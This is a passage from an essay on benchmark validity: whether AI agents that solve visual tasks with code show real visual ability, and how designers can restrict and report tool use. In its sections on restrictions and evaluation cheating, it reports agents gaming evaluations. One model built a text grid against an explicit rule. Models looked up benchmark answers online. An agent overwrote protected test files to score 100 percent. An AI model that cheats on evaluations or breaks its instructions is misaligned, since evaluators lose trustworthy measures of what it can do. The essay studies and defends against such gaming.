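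Another experiment raises the same doubt. Shao and colleagues used a smaller training set and removed the reasoning, the code or both from its examples. Over three benchmarks, the model averaged 73.1 percent with the full text, 66.3 without the code and 61.8 without the reasoning, but 71.6 with both removed. They attribute this last score to the model going back to answering directly. That is plausible, but the score also means that the text added at most about 1.5 points over having none.

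They also gave another model, Gemini 3 Flash, different information about 1,000 of the training examples. It answered 51.2 percent correctly from the question alone, 73.5 percent with the picture added, 73.1 percent with the text of the tool request instead of the picture, and 79.4 percent with both. The text helped almost as much as the picture, but a model that could see the picture had written that text, including the reasoning before the call. Gemini may therefore have been using a partial symbolic state that the other model had already extracted.

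In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo and colleagues ran a related test without retraining. They took finished runs, deleted either the tool call or its result, and had the model answer again. They counted how often the new answer matched the original, meaning both were right or both were wrong. On photographs, DeepEyesV2 matched 90.0 percent of the time when it kept only the call and 82.8 percent when it kept only the result. It matched 82.9 percent of the time with tools switched off entirely, so the result alone made almost no difference. Thyme matched more than 99 percent of the time whether it kept only the call or only the result.

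These experiments used only a few fairly small models. TextCall's results come from one model, one training set and one training run per version, so they don't show that larger agents could do without returned images.

### Applying the tests to solvers

Wang et al. and Shao et al. mainly studied cropping and zooming, so applying their methods to solver calls extends their work. Withholding a solver's output would probably matter more than withholding a crop, because a solver returns a route that the model would otherwise have to work out, while a crop enlarges part of a picture the model already has.

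An evaluator could still replace the output of the agent's program. In the invented 8-by-8 maze, the correct route has 18 moves, and misreading one wall produces a false route of 14. The harness could run the program normally but return the false route. If the agent answered 14, its answer would have come from the program's output. If it answered 18, it might have found the route without the program, or it might have checked the false route against the picture and rejected it.

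The closest existing evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 calculations and a program for running code, then changed the numbers that the code printed. In the main test, they multiplied or divided each result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.25, a result of 200 could become 250, 160, −250 or −160.

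On average, the models gave the false number 35.5 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 4.9 percent for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. On problems that a model had usually solved without tools, the average was still 33.5 percent. So a model that can solve a problem alone may still take its answer from the program when it has one.

When a model didn't repeat the false number, it is harder to tell why. It may have done the calculation itself, or noticed a problem and run more code. Yang and colleagues found that models often made more tool calls when the results were false, especially to the code tool. An evaluator who falsifies a maze route therefore has to decide what happens when the agent runs its program again.

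Another option is to ask for an answer before and after each tool call. *ToolGate* (2026) describes this test for Qwen3-VL-30B with visual tools on five benchmarks. Most calls left the answer unchanged. In 309 cases, the model had the correct answer before the tool returned something wrong, and it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9 percent). This method doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, so it could work with closed models if the harness can interrupt them. But it would miss cases where a call makes the model more confident without changing its answer.

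### Reading the logs and the code

An evaluator who can't interfere with a run can still read its log. A complete log lists every tool call, the code that ran, the text or images that came back, and the order of events. Four invented lines of Python show what to look for:

```
show(image.crop((300, 200, 500, 400)))
wall = brightness(image, x, y) < 40
grid = ["S.#", "#..", "..G"]
path = breadth_first_search(grid)
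```

The first line crops the image to give the model a closer view, but the model still has to recognize what the crop shows. The second line measures a pixel, so code does some of the extraction. The third contains a grid that the model typed in. The last line searches that grid, so code does the solving.

The typed-in grid is the hardest of these to interpret, because the model may have read it from the picture or an earlier script may have printed it. To find out, the evaluator has to trace the grid back through the log. If no script produced it and the agent had viewed the picture, the model probably read it from the picture.

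The final answer also needs to match the log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an automatic check that compares each log with a reference. The check covers which tools the agent called, which inputs those tools received, and whether the values in the answer came from a tool's output. The paper also examines agents that report results from tools they never ran. For a maze, a similar check could compare the route in the answer with the route the search program printed. A mismatch would mean the agent had changed the route or found it in some other way.

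Even a match doesn't prove that the program was necessary. A careful reader can dismiss a call that only displays the original picture again, as in the street-food question, but calls that look useful are harder to judge. Guo and colleagues sorted tool calls by the role they appeared to play, and found that the same agent could also solve most of the questions with a "genuine contribution" when it had no tools. A log only shows what the agent did in one run, so finding out whether it needed the tool requires another run without it.

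A model's written reasoning can provide some of the missing evidence, because an answer that appears before a tool call probably didn't come from that call. Wang and colleagues found that models had settled on their final answer in writing before the first tool call in about 58 percent of the runs where the crops appeared to make no difference, compared with about 28 percent of the calibrated runs.

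But written reasoning can also mislead, as DeepEyes's account of the glove did. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, some models questioned a tool's false result in their reasoning and stated the correct value, but then gave the false one as their answer without a warning. An evaluator who read only the reasoning might conclude that the model had rejected the tool's output.

Evaluators can't read the full reasoning of some of the strongest models, such as GPT-5.5. If such a model types a complete grid into its first program, evaluators can tell from the log that it read the picture somehow, but not whether it first wrote the grid out row by row or corrected it along the way. It may even have found the route in its reasoning and run the search only to confirm it. If the model answers without calling a tool, the log contains only the question, the picture and the answer.

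## Does solving a visual task with code make the score invalid?

A log can show beyond doubt that an agent solved its mazes by extracting a grid and running a search program. It can't settle whether the score is invalid, because validity concerns what people conclude from a score. The argument against the score has three premises:

1. People read the score as evidence that the model has a visual ability, such as spatial reasoning.
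2. The agent got its answers by a process that doesn't need that ability.
3. A score is evidence of an ability only if success depends on that ability.

If all three are true, the score doesn't support that interpretation. The routes are still correct, though, and the model may still have the ability. For example, GPT-5.5 could read most of MazeBench's walls without tools, but a run with code would have hidden that skill.

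### Users give agents code

The first premise is often false, because many people who look at a score don't care how well the model sees. A company that wants an agent to find routes on site plans will give it Python and would never run it without tools, so only the score with tools describes the agent it would use.

That practical reading needs evidence too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing people, sets out a chain of inferences from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. For the company, the first inference is that the grader marked the routes correctly. The second is that the agent would do as well on similar mazes, the third is that it would do as well on the company's own site plans, and the last is that the company should buy it. A search program strongly supports the inference to similar mazes, since it works on any correct grid. It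 doesn't support the inference to site plans if those are creased, shaded scans that the agent can't turn into a grid.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, gather evidence for and against the conditions it depends on, and narrow it to what the evidence supports. Here the narrower conclusion might be that the agent solves mazes supplied as clean digital images.

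*An Exam for Active Observers* describes its own runs with code as measuring "tool-orchestrated visual problem solving", which includes breaking a question into steps that a program can check, writing extraction code that handles noisy images, and recognizing when a result needs inspection. The paper reports these runs as a supplementary experiment and leaves a proper benchmark of that skill to future work.

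### Extraction can need perception

An agent that extracts a maze from an image has to decide which pixels are walls, choose a threshold and notice when the result is wrong. If it needs sight for any of this, the second premise is doubtful. *An Exam for Active Observers* argues that tools need perception to be reliable. A person can look back at a picture and see that a dashed route continues past the point where a tracing program stopped, while the program "may return a confident but incorrect answer".

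How much the agent needs to see depends on the picture. GLM-5 did well on VBVR-Pro's flat, computer-drawn pictures even though it apparently couldn't process images. o3 could tell from printed numbers that its first threshold had failed. The premise is therefore much more likely to be true for clean pictures than for realistic ones.

Even when extraction needs perception, it may need a different kind from the one the score is supposed to measure. Noticing that a red line crosses a hedge is easier than finding the way through the maze. *An Exam for Active Observers* concedes that such checks are "a lower bar than solving the task through vision alone". A high score on realistic mazes would then be some evidence that the agent can recognize walls, but little evidence that it can plan a route by eye.

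### No single process defines spatial reasoning

Another objection to the second premise is that it assumes spatial reasoning has to work as it does in people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this kind of assumption mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if people add differently, while a model that looks up memorized sums is not, because it can't handle new ones. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is, and breadth-first search is very general.

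*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) found that some visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Earlier researchers had suggested that these tasks do require it. The finding supports the objection, since a task may not need the process that people expect. But it also supports the argument against the score, because solving a task that doesn't need a process is poor evidence of having that process.

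The argument can be made without assuming anything about human methods. If we define spatial reasoning broadly enough to include a graph search, the agent reasons spatially whenever its program runs, and its score supports that claim about the agent. The model itself recognized that a maze is a graph and wrote a textbook algorithm, which takes real skill, but a different skill from spatial reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf mainly discuss methods that a network has learned and carries out itself, so applying their point to a separate program requires a further argument.

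They also discuss a case in which the lack of a Python interpreter may hide an ability. Language models did worse on analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet was shuffled. Some took this as a failure of analogical reasoning. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without Python. If the test is about analogy, counting is incidental, and using code for it only removes an obstacle.

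The same reasoning can be applied to a maze, but what counts as incidental changes with the claim:

| Claim about the model | Code may do | The model must do |
|---|---|---|
| It can see the layout | The search | Reading the walls |
| It can plan a route | Reading the walls | The search |

An agent that uses code for both steps provides little evidence for either claim.

### People use rulers and notes

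People use tools too. An architect measures a drawing with a ruler, and a student who can't multiply two long numbers mentally can often do it on paper. We don't usually conclude that they lack the relevant ability, so it may seem unfair to count tool use against a model.

A ruler is acceptable in a geometry exam but spoils a test of judging lengths by eye. Scratch paper extends a student's memory, but the student still carries out each step, much as a model does when it reasons in writing. In contrast, a program that solves a maze carries out the steps for the model.

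Permission to use a tool doesn't make a score valid either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* discusses exams that allow AI because they test how well people use it. Even for these exams, the paper describes copying an AI's answer as a "new and unusually powerful source of construct-irrelevant easiness".

The third premise does need a correction, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose that, without code, a model with good spatial reasoning solves 90 percent of mazes and a model without it solves 10 percent. Each solved maze then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by

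0.90 / 0.10 = 9

With code, the two models might solve 98 and 95 percent, so each solved maze multiplies the odds by only

0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03

If the results are independent, the agent would have to solve about 71 mazes in a row with code to provide as much evidence as solving one maze without it. These figures are invented, but they show how a score can still be evidence of an ability, though very weak evidence.

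In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue more strictly that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. VisualCoding's frozen programs broke that causal link on mazes, since they gave four very different models the same score.

Agents normally write their own programs, so better models may still score higher. But their scores can be an unreliable indirect measure of visual ability, even if models with better vision also tend to program better. For example, Kimi K2.6 beat K2.5 on BabyVision by far more with Python than without it.

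### What would be fair conditions?

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is how it behaves when it has to use that knowledge. A student who cheats performs well without competence. Firestone is more interested in the reverse, when a system has competence but performs badly. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

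He draws three recommendations from earlier experiments. The first is to give machines human limits. In one study, researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of several image-recognition networks, then altered a picture of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. People who saw the altered picture briefly also took it for a dog. The second is to give people the machine's limits. When people had to label strange patterns using only the labels available to a network, they agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. The third is to adapt the task to each participant, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

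For a visual benchmark, the first two recommendations suggest giving people and models the same access to measurement. The comparison with adults on BabyVision did not do this. Python gives a model exact pixel values and a nearly instant search, which people don't have when they solve a maze by eye. Firestone mentions a similar complaint about game-playing systems that can see the whole map all the time and respond faster than any person.

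The third recommendation might seem to justify giving Python only to the models, because they have to express spatial knowledge in words and code could be a better way to express it. Firestone's account of the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky suggests how to check this. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught Nim American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Sign language removed a physical obstacle without supplying the grammar, so the result was informative whether Nim succeeded or failed.

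An accommodation is fair in this sense if a system that lacks the ability being tested would still fail. Python doesn't meet this standard in a perception test on clean pictures, because GLM-5 could use it to do well without seeing them. Written reasoning comes much closer, since it can't measure a wall that the vision encoder missed. It is therefore reasonable to allow in a test of perception, but not in a test of planning by sight, where the model could use it to search a text grid.

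*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Firestone's distinction to warn against both finding human-like abilities in a model too readily and dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a familiar human form. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second error anthropodenial. Someone interpreting a visual benchmark makes the first error by treating every score achieved with code as proof that the model can see, and the second by treating every use of code as proof that it can't.

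### A benchmark in which code is the construct

Some visual tests are designed to measure whether an agent can write a program to solve the task. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced one of these, Code-with-Image Bench, which has 30 kinds of task with 100 test questions each. Most require numbers too fine to judge by eye, such as the exact RGB colour of a swatch or the spacing of faint stripes.

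In one task, a program has shifted a photograph sideways and up or down, and whatever left one edge has reappeared at the opposite edge. The agent must report both shifts to within two pixels. If a picture is 512 pixels square and every shift is equally likely, a random guess succeeds about once in 10,000 tries:

(5/512) × (5/512) ≈ 1/10,500

A person might notice a seam where the image's original edges now meet but would struggle to locate it precisely, whereas a program can compare each column of pixels with the next and look for the largest jump.

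The program can also fail without warning. Image files often store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and some Python arrays can't hold negative values. Subtracting 120 from 119 in such an array gives 255 instead of −1, so a barely visible change looks like a very large one. Yang, Wu and colleagues found such errors in the models' programs, along with positions that were off by one.

They also let four models learn from their failed programs. Each model tested repairs on training questions with known answers and wrote short notes for future attempts. It kept the notes for a task only if they raised its score on separate questions by at least three points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all 30 tasks.

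| Model | No tools, no reasoning | No tools, with reasoning | Python | Python and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 12.9 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.6 | 14.4 | 32.6 | 55.9 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 10.8 | 11.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 30.6 |

The second premise of the argument against the score is false here. The score is used to claim that the agent can choose, write and debug a visual algorithm, and the agent normally has to do those things to succeed. When it had Python, Qwen3.5-27B ran code in 99.9 percent of its attempts. Access to Python wasn't enough by itself, since Qwen3.5-9B gained only a little from it.

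But Yang, Wu and colleagues go too far when they say that no amount of looking can determine any of the answers. GPT-5.6-luna got 73 percent of the image-shift questions right with no tools and no reasoning, which is far above chance, so it must have obtained the shift through its vision encoder. The paper reports no attempts by people, and some of the other tasks, such as jigsaws and counting glowing spots, look possible by eye.

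On 9 of the 30 tasks, GPT-5.6-luna did better by reasoning without tools than by using Python. Reasoning was turned off in the Python runs, so the comparison doesn't show that code made the model do worse. With both reasoning and Python available, it might have scored above 43 percent.

A benchmark for code can also have shortcuts. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 11.1 to 34.5 percent when it received notes written by the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and this was higher than its score with its own notes. This gain is good evidence that the smaller model can follow a written procedure, but weaker evidence that it can devise one.

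### A maze, a rotation item and a chart

A maze score earned with code supports the claim that the agent can solve clean mazes, but not that the model can plan a route by sight. To test whether the agent can solve more than clean mazes, an evaluator could draw the same 100 mazes twice, once in flat black and white and once as realistic hedges. If the agent solved 98 clean mazes and 20 hedge mazes, its success would depend heavily on the clean drawing. People should try both sets too, because the hedge mazes might be harder for anyone to see.

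Solving 95 of the hedge mazes would greatly strengthen the claim about the agent. It would strengthen the claim about the model's sight less, since the agent might have written better extraction code. Coding agents got full marks on VBVR-Pro's clean mazes but solved fewer than half of ActiveVision's realistic tracing pictures, which suggests that success on clean images does not carry over well to realistic ones. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

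The score is harder to defend for mental rotation, because the construct is named after a process. Luo and colleagues note that researchers commonly attribute mental rotation in people to visual simulation. A program can find matching shapes without simulating anything, by listing the side lengths and corner angles in order around each outline. Turning a shape changes neither, so two matching shapes give the same list from some starting point. A mirror image gives the list in reverse order.

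One task in the Code-with-Image Bench asks which two of several outlined shapes match after a rotation or flip. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No tools, no reasoning | No tools, with reasoning | Python | Python and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 10 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 11 | 33 | 17 | 35 |

Qwen's 67 percent is evidence that it can write a program to match outlines, but very weak evidence of mental rotation, since it scored 10 percent without tools. GPT-5.6-luna's 17 percent is an equally poor guide to its ability, because it got nearly twice as many right by reasoning without code. An evaluator could check whether the agents' success extends beyond clean outlines by using photographs of objects or drawings of solid shapes with hidden faces, where a list of visible sides is not enough.

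Using code is often easiest to defend on chart questions, because people usually read charts to get an answer. Suppose one curve falls from 80 to 20 in four years and another from 60 to 14 in two, and the question is which falls faster. The rates are 15 and 23 a year. If the model reads the four values from the picture and uses Python only to divide, it has done all the visual work. The score is then evidence that the model can read charts, as long as mental arithmetic isn't part of the test.

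If a program separates a chart's curves by colour and measures their slopes, the score supports only the claim that the agent can answer questions about charts. That method may be better for someone who needs accurate figures, but it would fail on a black-and-white photocopy, where the curves might differ only in that one is solid and the other dashed. To answer correctly there, the agent would need another method, perhaps looking at the curves or writing a program that recognizes dashes.

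## How can benchmark designers limit or report the use of code?

Designers who want to measure an agent can allow code and say so. To measure what the model itself can see or plan, they have to restrict code during the test, and some restrictions are much stronger than others.

### Restricting what the agent can do

| Restriction, from weakest to strongest | What can still get through | Main cost |
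|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent not to use code | Any program, if the model ignores the rule | Someone has to check the logs |
| Remove solver and image libraries | Programs that the agent writes itself | Harmless image editing gets harder |
| Allow only cropping and zooming | Search in written reasoning, measurement by repeated cropping | No help with arithmetic or rotation |
| Switch off code execution | Search in written reasoning, answers in files or on websites | The score no longer describes an agent with code |
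| Also remove source files, metadata and network access | Search in written reasoning | The test takes more work to prepare |

An instruction is easy to add, but Sonnet 4.6 built a text grid in MazeBench even when the prompt forbade it. The wording also matters, because "Do not use code" leaves it unclear whether an agent may crop a picture with Python. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, guidance from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, recommends stating all the rules that evaluators will enforce and no others. If a rule is ambiguous, the score partly measures how willing each model is to exploit the ambiguity. A visual test could allow Python for cropping and enlarging but forbid it for reading pixel values or searching for a route.

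NIST also advises evaluators to enforce their rules by reviewing logs or by having an AI judge fail the runs that break them. In their tests on VBVR-Pro, Luo and colleagues banned image and video generators, then audited every log and program to confirm that the agents had complied. A call to an image generator is fairly easy to spot, but it takes more judgement to decide whether a program that crops a picture and averages the crop's colours has broken a rule against measuring.

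Removing libraries sounds stricter but achieves little, because a maze solver needs only a few lines of ordinary Python:

```
came_from = {start: None}
queue = [start]
for cell in queue:
    for n in open_neighbours(cell):
        if n not in came_from:
            came_from[n] = cell
            queue.append(n)
```

Following `came_from` back from the goal gives a shortest route. Removing the image libraries is more of an obstacle, but an agent can still decode a PNG file with the decompression module that comes with Python. If the sandbox allows agents to install packages, as Luo and colleagues' sandbox did, an agent can reinstall them.

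Designers can go further by replacing the Python interpreter with a tool that can only crop and enlarge images. The tool should return only images. One inspection tool in Vis2State returned pixel colours, which lets a model extract a grid without recognizing the colours itself.

A model can measure exact positions even with a tool that only returns pictures. To find the edge of a wall in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, for example, it can crop the left half, check whether the edge is there, and keep halving the part that contains it. Ten crops are enough to locate the edge to a single pixel, because 2^10 = 1,024. Designers can prevent this by limiting the number of crops or by offering only a few fixed views, such as the four quarters of the picture.

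Switching off code execution in the harness stops every program, including ones the designers didn't anticipate. Some hosted models have code execution built in, so evaluators have to switch that off too. The drawback is that the model loses help with steps that aren't part of the test, such as arithmetic. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting every model answer with an expression and having the grader calculate it. Otherwise scores could be hard to compare, because GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator and other evaluators might not. A chart benchmark could likewise accept "(80 − 20) / 4" as the rate at which a curve falls, so that a model without Python wouldn't lose points for a division error.

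The strictest set-up also removes anything that describes the picture in another form. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) describes 6,000 visual puzzles that a program draws as vector files. Each puzzle comes with a JSON file with enough information to regenerate it, and the generator's code is public. When a model has to draw its solution, the required file name includes the puzzle's seed, the number that fixes the generator's random choices. An agent that could download and run the generator might recreate a maze without reading the picture. Random file names and an offline sandbox would prevent this.

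Password-protecting such files is less reliable than removing them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100 percent without solving anything. Network access carries a similar risk. According to NIST's *Background*, the company Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online, and that their performance fell by about 15 percent when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

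Removing files and network access doesn't stop a program from measuring the picture, so this restriction would rank much lower without the others. It matters most when designers allow code. They can then also remove the picture itself from the disk, as in MarrBench, although the agent can still type the picture in as a grid and search it with code.

### A solver check before release

Designers can test how easily code solves their visual tasks by trying to write programs that solve them. For each kind of task, they could give a programmer or coding agent a fixed amount of time, such as eight hours, and some practice pictures with answers. The program may use only ordinary image processing, such as colour thresholds and edge detection, followed by any solver. It may not use a vision model to read the picture, because designers then couldn't tell whether a success came from the model's visual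 perception or from the image processing. The designers run the finished program on new pictures and revise or label any kind of task that it solves too often.

Benchmark designers need many more new pictures than ActiveVision's five per task to test whether a program can solve a task. Even a program that fails on 20 in a row could plausibly solve 14 percent of such pictures, because a program with that success rate would fail on all 20 about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

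No published benchmark seems to do exactly this yet, although some designers may run such checks without reporting them. The closest example is the test of coding agents in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Running three agents on 85 pictures took about 58 hours of agent time and cost $1,241, which many research groups could afford. But the agents could look at the pictures as well as measure them, and the paper doesn't use their scores to revise or label particular tasks.

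Luo and colleagues did set a fixed budget and withhold the benchmark's metadata, but they ran their test after VBVR-Pro's release, and their main agents could also view the pictures. Those agents did so well that a similar check before release would have given VBVR-Pro's designers good reason to label most of the benchmark as solvable by coding agents.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up after studying 17 widely used benchmarks, recommends an "oracle solver", a program that completes every task automatically. The solver is meant to prove that the tasks can be solved. It may do this by applying a stored solution, so it doesn't show whether an agent could take a shortcut.

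The checklist's advice to look for odd patterns in trial runs is more useful here. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack. The agents were supposed to make the website contact a certain server, but they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this direct access lowered their success rate by 10 percent. In a maze benchmark, equal success on 8-by-8 and 64-by-64 mazes would be suspicious, because size makes little difference to a search program.

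A benchmark's own grader can also help an agent solve it. In some of the puzzles by Medeiros, a model has to draw what a grid of coloured cells will look like after several steps under a given rule. The grader converts the drawing back into a grid by sampling the colour at the centre of each cell. The grader's code is public, and an agent could use the same method to read the question.

Labelling the tasks that a program solves is usually safer than deleting them. If designers keep only the pictures that one program failed on, they select for whatever caused the failures, which might be shadows rather than difficult spatial relations. The label should include the date of the check, since later agents may solve more of the tasks.

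### Making extraction harder

According to Zhu and colleagues, a task should be solvable "if and only if" the agent has the ability being tested. They give examples of tasks that an agent could pass without the ability and tasks that even a capable agent could fail. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, because the correct response to those tasks was to leave the bookings unchanged. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks.

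Making a picture harder to extract reduces the first problem but can cause the second. Objects at odd angles, irregular outlines, hidden faces and realistic textures like those in ActiveVision make simple pixel measurements less reliable. They can also make the picture harder for a model that relies on its vision encoder. For example, if a block with a wood texture lies on a wooden table, the model has to separate the block from the table before it can judge how the block has turned.

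Designers can measure how much difficulty they have added by showing people a plain and a harder version of every item, as with the flat and hedge mazes. If a program's score drops from 90 to 30 percent while people's scores stay near 95 percent, the change mainly affects code.

Testing people isn't enough, because a texture that doesn't bother them may still cause errors in a vision encoder. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any extra skill a task requires. The designers could ask the model to count the cubes in the textured block. If it can't, its wrong answer about the rotated block is poor evidence that it can't handle rotation.

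Designers can also change the question to one that a search program can't answer by itself. In one part of *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025), the model receives a puzzle and a written solution that contains an error, and has to identify the first wrong step. The puzzles come from China's civil service examination, and some involve mental rotation or folding.

The new question seems to measure a different skill, though. Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout had nearly the same average score when solving the puzzles (33.4 and 32.9 percent), but they found the wrong step in 60.9 and 24.3 percent of cases, respectively. Some of the errors also look suspicious without the picture, such as a step that accepts an answer "without checking further", so this kind of question needs its own blind control.

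### What the guidance covers

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's eight recommendations are to define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked questions, use statistics, analyze errors and justify the benchmark's validity. The review included benchmarks with images, but none of its recommendations is specific to vision.

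Under the full checklist, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, designers should specify the version of every tool and say whether they are evaluating a model or an agent framework. They should also report confidence intervals and scores for humans and for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met all the reporting criteria.

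The checklist doesn't mention images. It says that the agent should be completely isolated from the ground truth, which is hard to apply to a visual puzzle. A harness can hide a maze's answer file, but a solver can still work out the answer from the picture.

The CAISI guidance covers a wider range of behaviour. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST adds that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood it. By this definition, running a search program would be cheating in a test of visual planning, even if no rule forbade it, but not in a test of what an agent can get done.

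CAISI's examples of cheating come from programming and cybersecurity and involve looking up solutions or fooling the grader. Such cheating produced successful solutions in 0.1 to 4.8 percent of the logs, depending on the benchmark and the method, and Hamin and Edelman treat these figures as lower bounds. A solver could affect nearly every item in a maze benchmark, so discarding a few runs wouldn't be enough. NIST suggests checking for common violations as part of the scoring.

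NIST has also announced a testing programme for vision-language models. It keeps the images in a closed environment to prevent developers from training on the test data, which is a separate problem from the use of code.

### What to report

For a visual benchmark, a useful report would include at least the following:

- **Scores with and without tools.** Both runs should use the same model version and the same tasks, and the report should list every tool, including cropping.
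- **Effort and time.** Both runs should have the same reasoning setting, total token limit and time limit. In Moonshot AI's tests of Kimi K2.6, the stated limits allowed up to 33 times as many tokens with Python as without it.
- **Conditions for people.** Readers need to know how many people took part, how long they had, and whether they could zoom in, take notes or use a program.
- **Cost.** *An Exam for Active Observers* is a good model, since it lists time, price, tool calls and tokens for each agent, along with the time people took.
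- **Logs.** These should include the code that ran and the images that tools returned.

Readers of published logs can find differences between evaluations that nobody thought to document. NIST discovered from other evaluators' logs that they had run SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, without internet access, while NIST's own center, CAISI, had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear which setup was correct. If publishing every log would expose the test questions, evaluators can release a representative sample.

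### An invented mental-rotation benchmark

Suppose a team wants to measure mental rotation. (The benchmark and its results are invented.) The team first writes down its claim that a model without tools can recognize a solid object from a new angle and distinguish it from its mirror image. The team leaves out how the model does this, because a score can't show whether the model mentally rotated an image.

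Each of the 200 items shows two drawings of a chain of cubes with two right-angle bends and three arms that point in three perpendicular directions. The model must classify the second drawing as either the same solid rotated in space or its mirror image. Each answer is correct for half of the items, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

The team then considers how a program could solve this. If the three arms, taken in order along the chain, point in directions a, b and c, the program can calculate

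h = a · (b × c)

For arms that point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), h is 1. Rotating the solid never changes h, but mirroring it reverses the sign of h. Swapping left and right, for example, changes the first arm to (−1, 0, 0) and h to −1. Once a program has the directions of the arms in both drawings, it only has to compare the signs of h.

In the solver check, a programmer gets eight hours to write a program that solves the items. The program uses the sharp black edges in the drawings to work out the directions, and answers 91 percent of new items correctly. The team therefore redraws every item with wood textures, uneven light and no outlines. After another eight hours, the programmer's best program scores 58 percent on the redrawn items. The team keeps both versions and labels the plain one as solvable by code, with the date of the check.

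It also checks whether the textures make the solids harder to see. Thirty adults do almost as well on the textured drawings as on the plain ones. The model counts the cubes correctly in 97 percent of the plain drawings and 95 percent of the textured ones, so it can evidently make out the solids in both.

The model runs with the same reasoning setting in every condition, and with the same limits of 30,000 tokens and ten minutes per item. People can zoom in but can't take notes or use code. The team publishes this table, with scores as percentages of correct answers:

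| Participant | Tools | Plain | Textured | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Zoom | 94 | 92 | 8 seconds | – |
| Model | None | 64 | 62 | 45 seconds | $0.05 |
| Model | Crop and zoom | 65 | 66 | 70 seconds | $0.08 |
| Model | Python | 95 | 71 | 4 minutes | $0.60 |
| Programmer's solver | Code only | 91 | 58 | 1 second | – |

The team's main result is the model's score of 62 percent on textured drawings without tools. With 200 items, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 69 percent, so the model does better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. It would get the same score by solving 24 percent of the items and guessing on the rest, since 24 + 76/2 = 62. By the same calculation, people's score corresponds to solving 84 percent of the items.

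The team reports the 95 percent score with Python separately, describes it as an agent's score on plain drawings, and notes that a program with no vision model scored 91. It doesn't claim that the model beats people at mental rotation, because the people had no Python. It publishes the logs for 40 of the items, including every crop and program, and keeps the other 160 items private to test later models.
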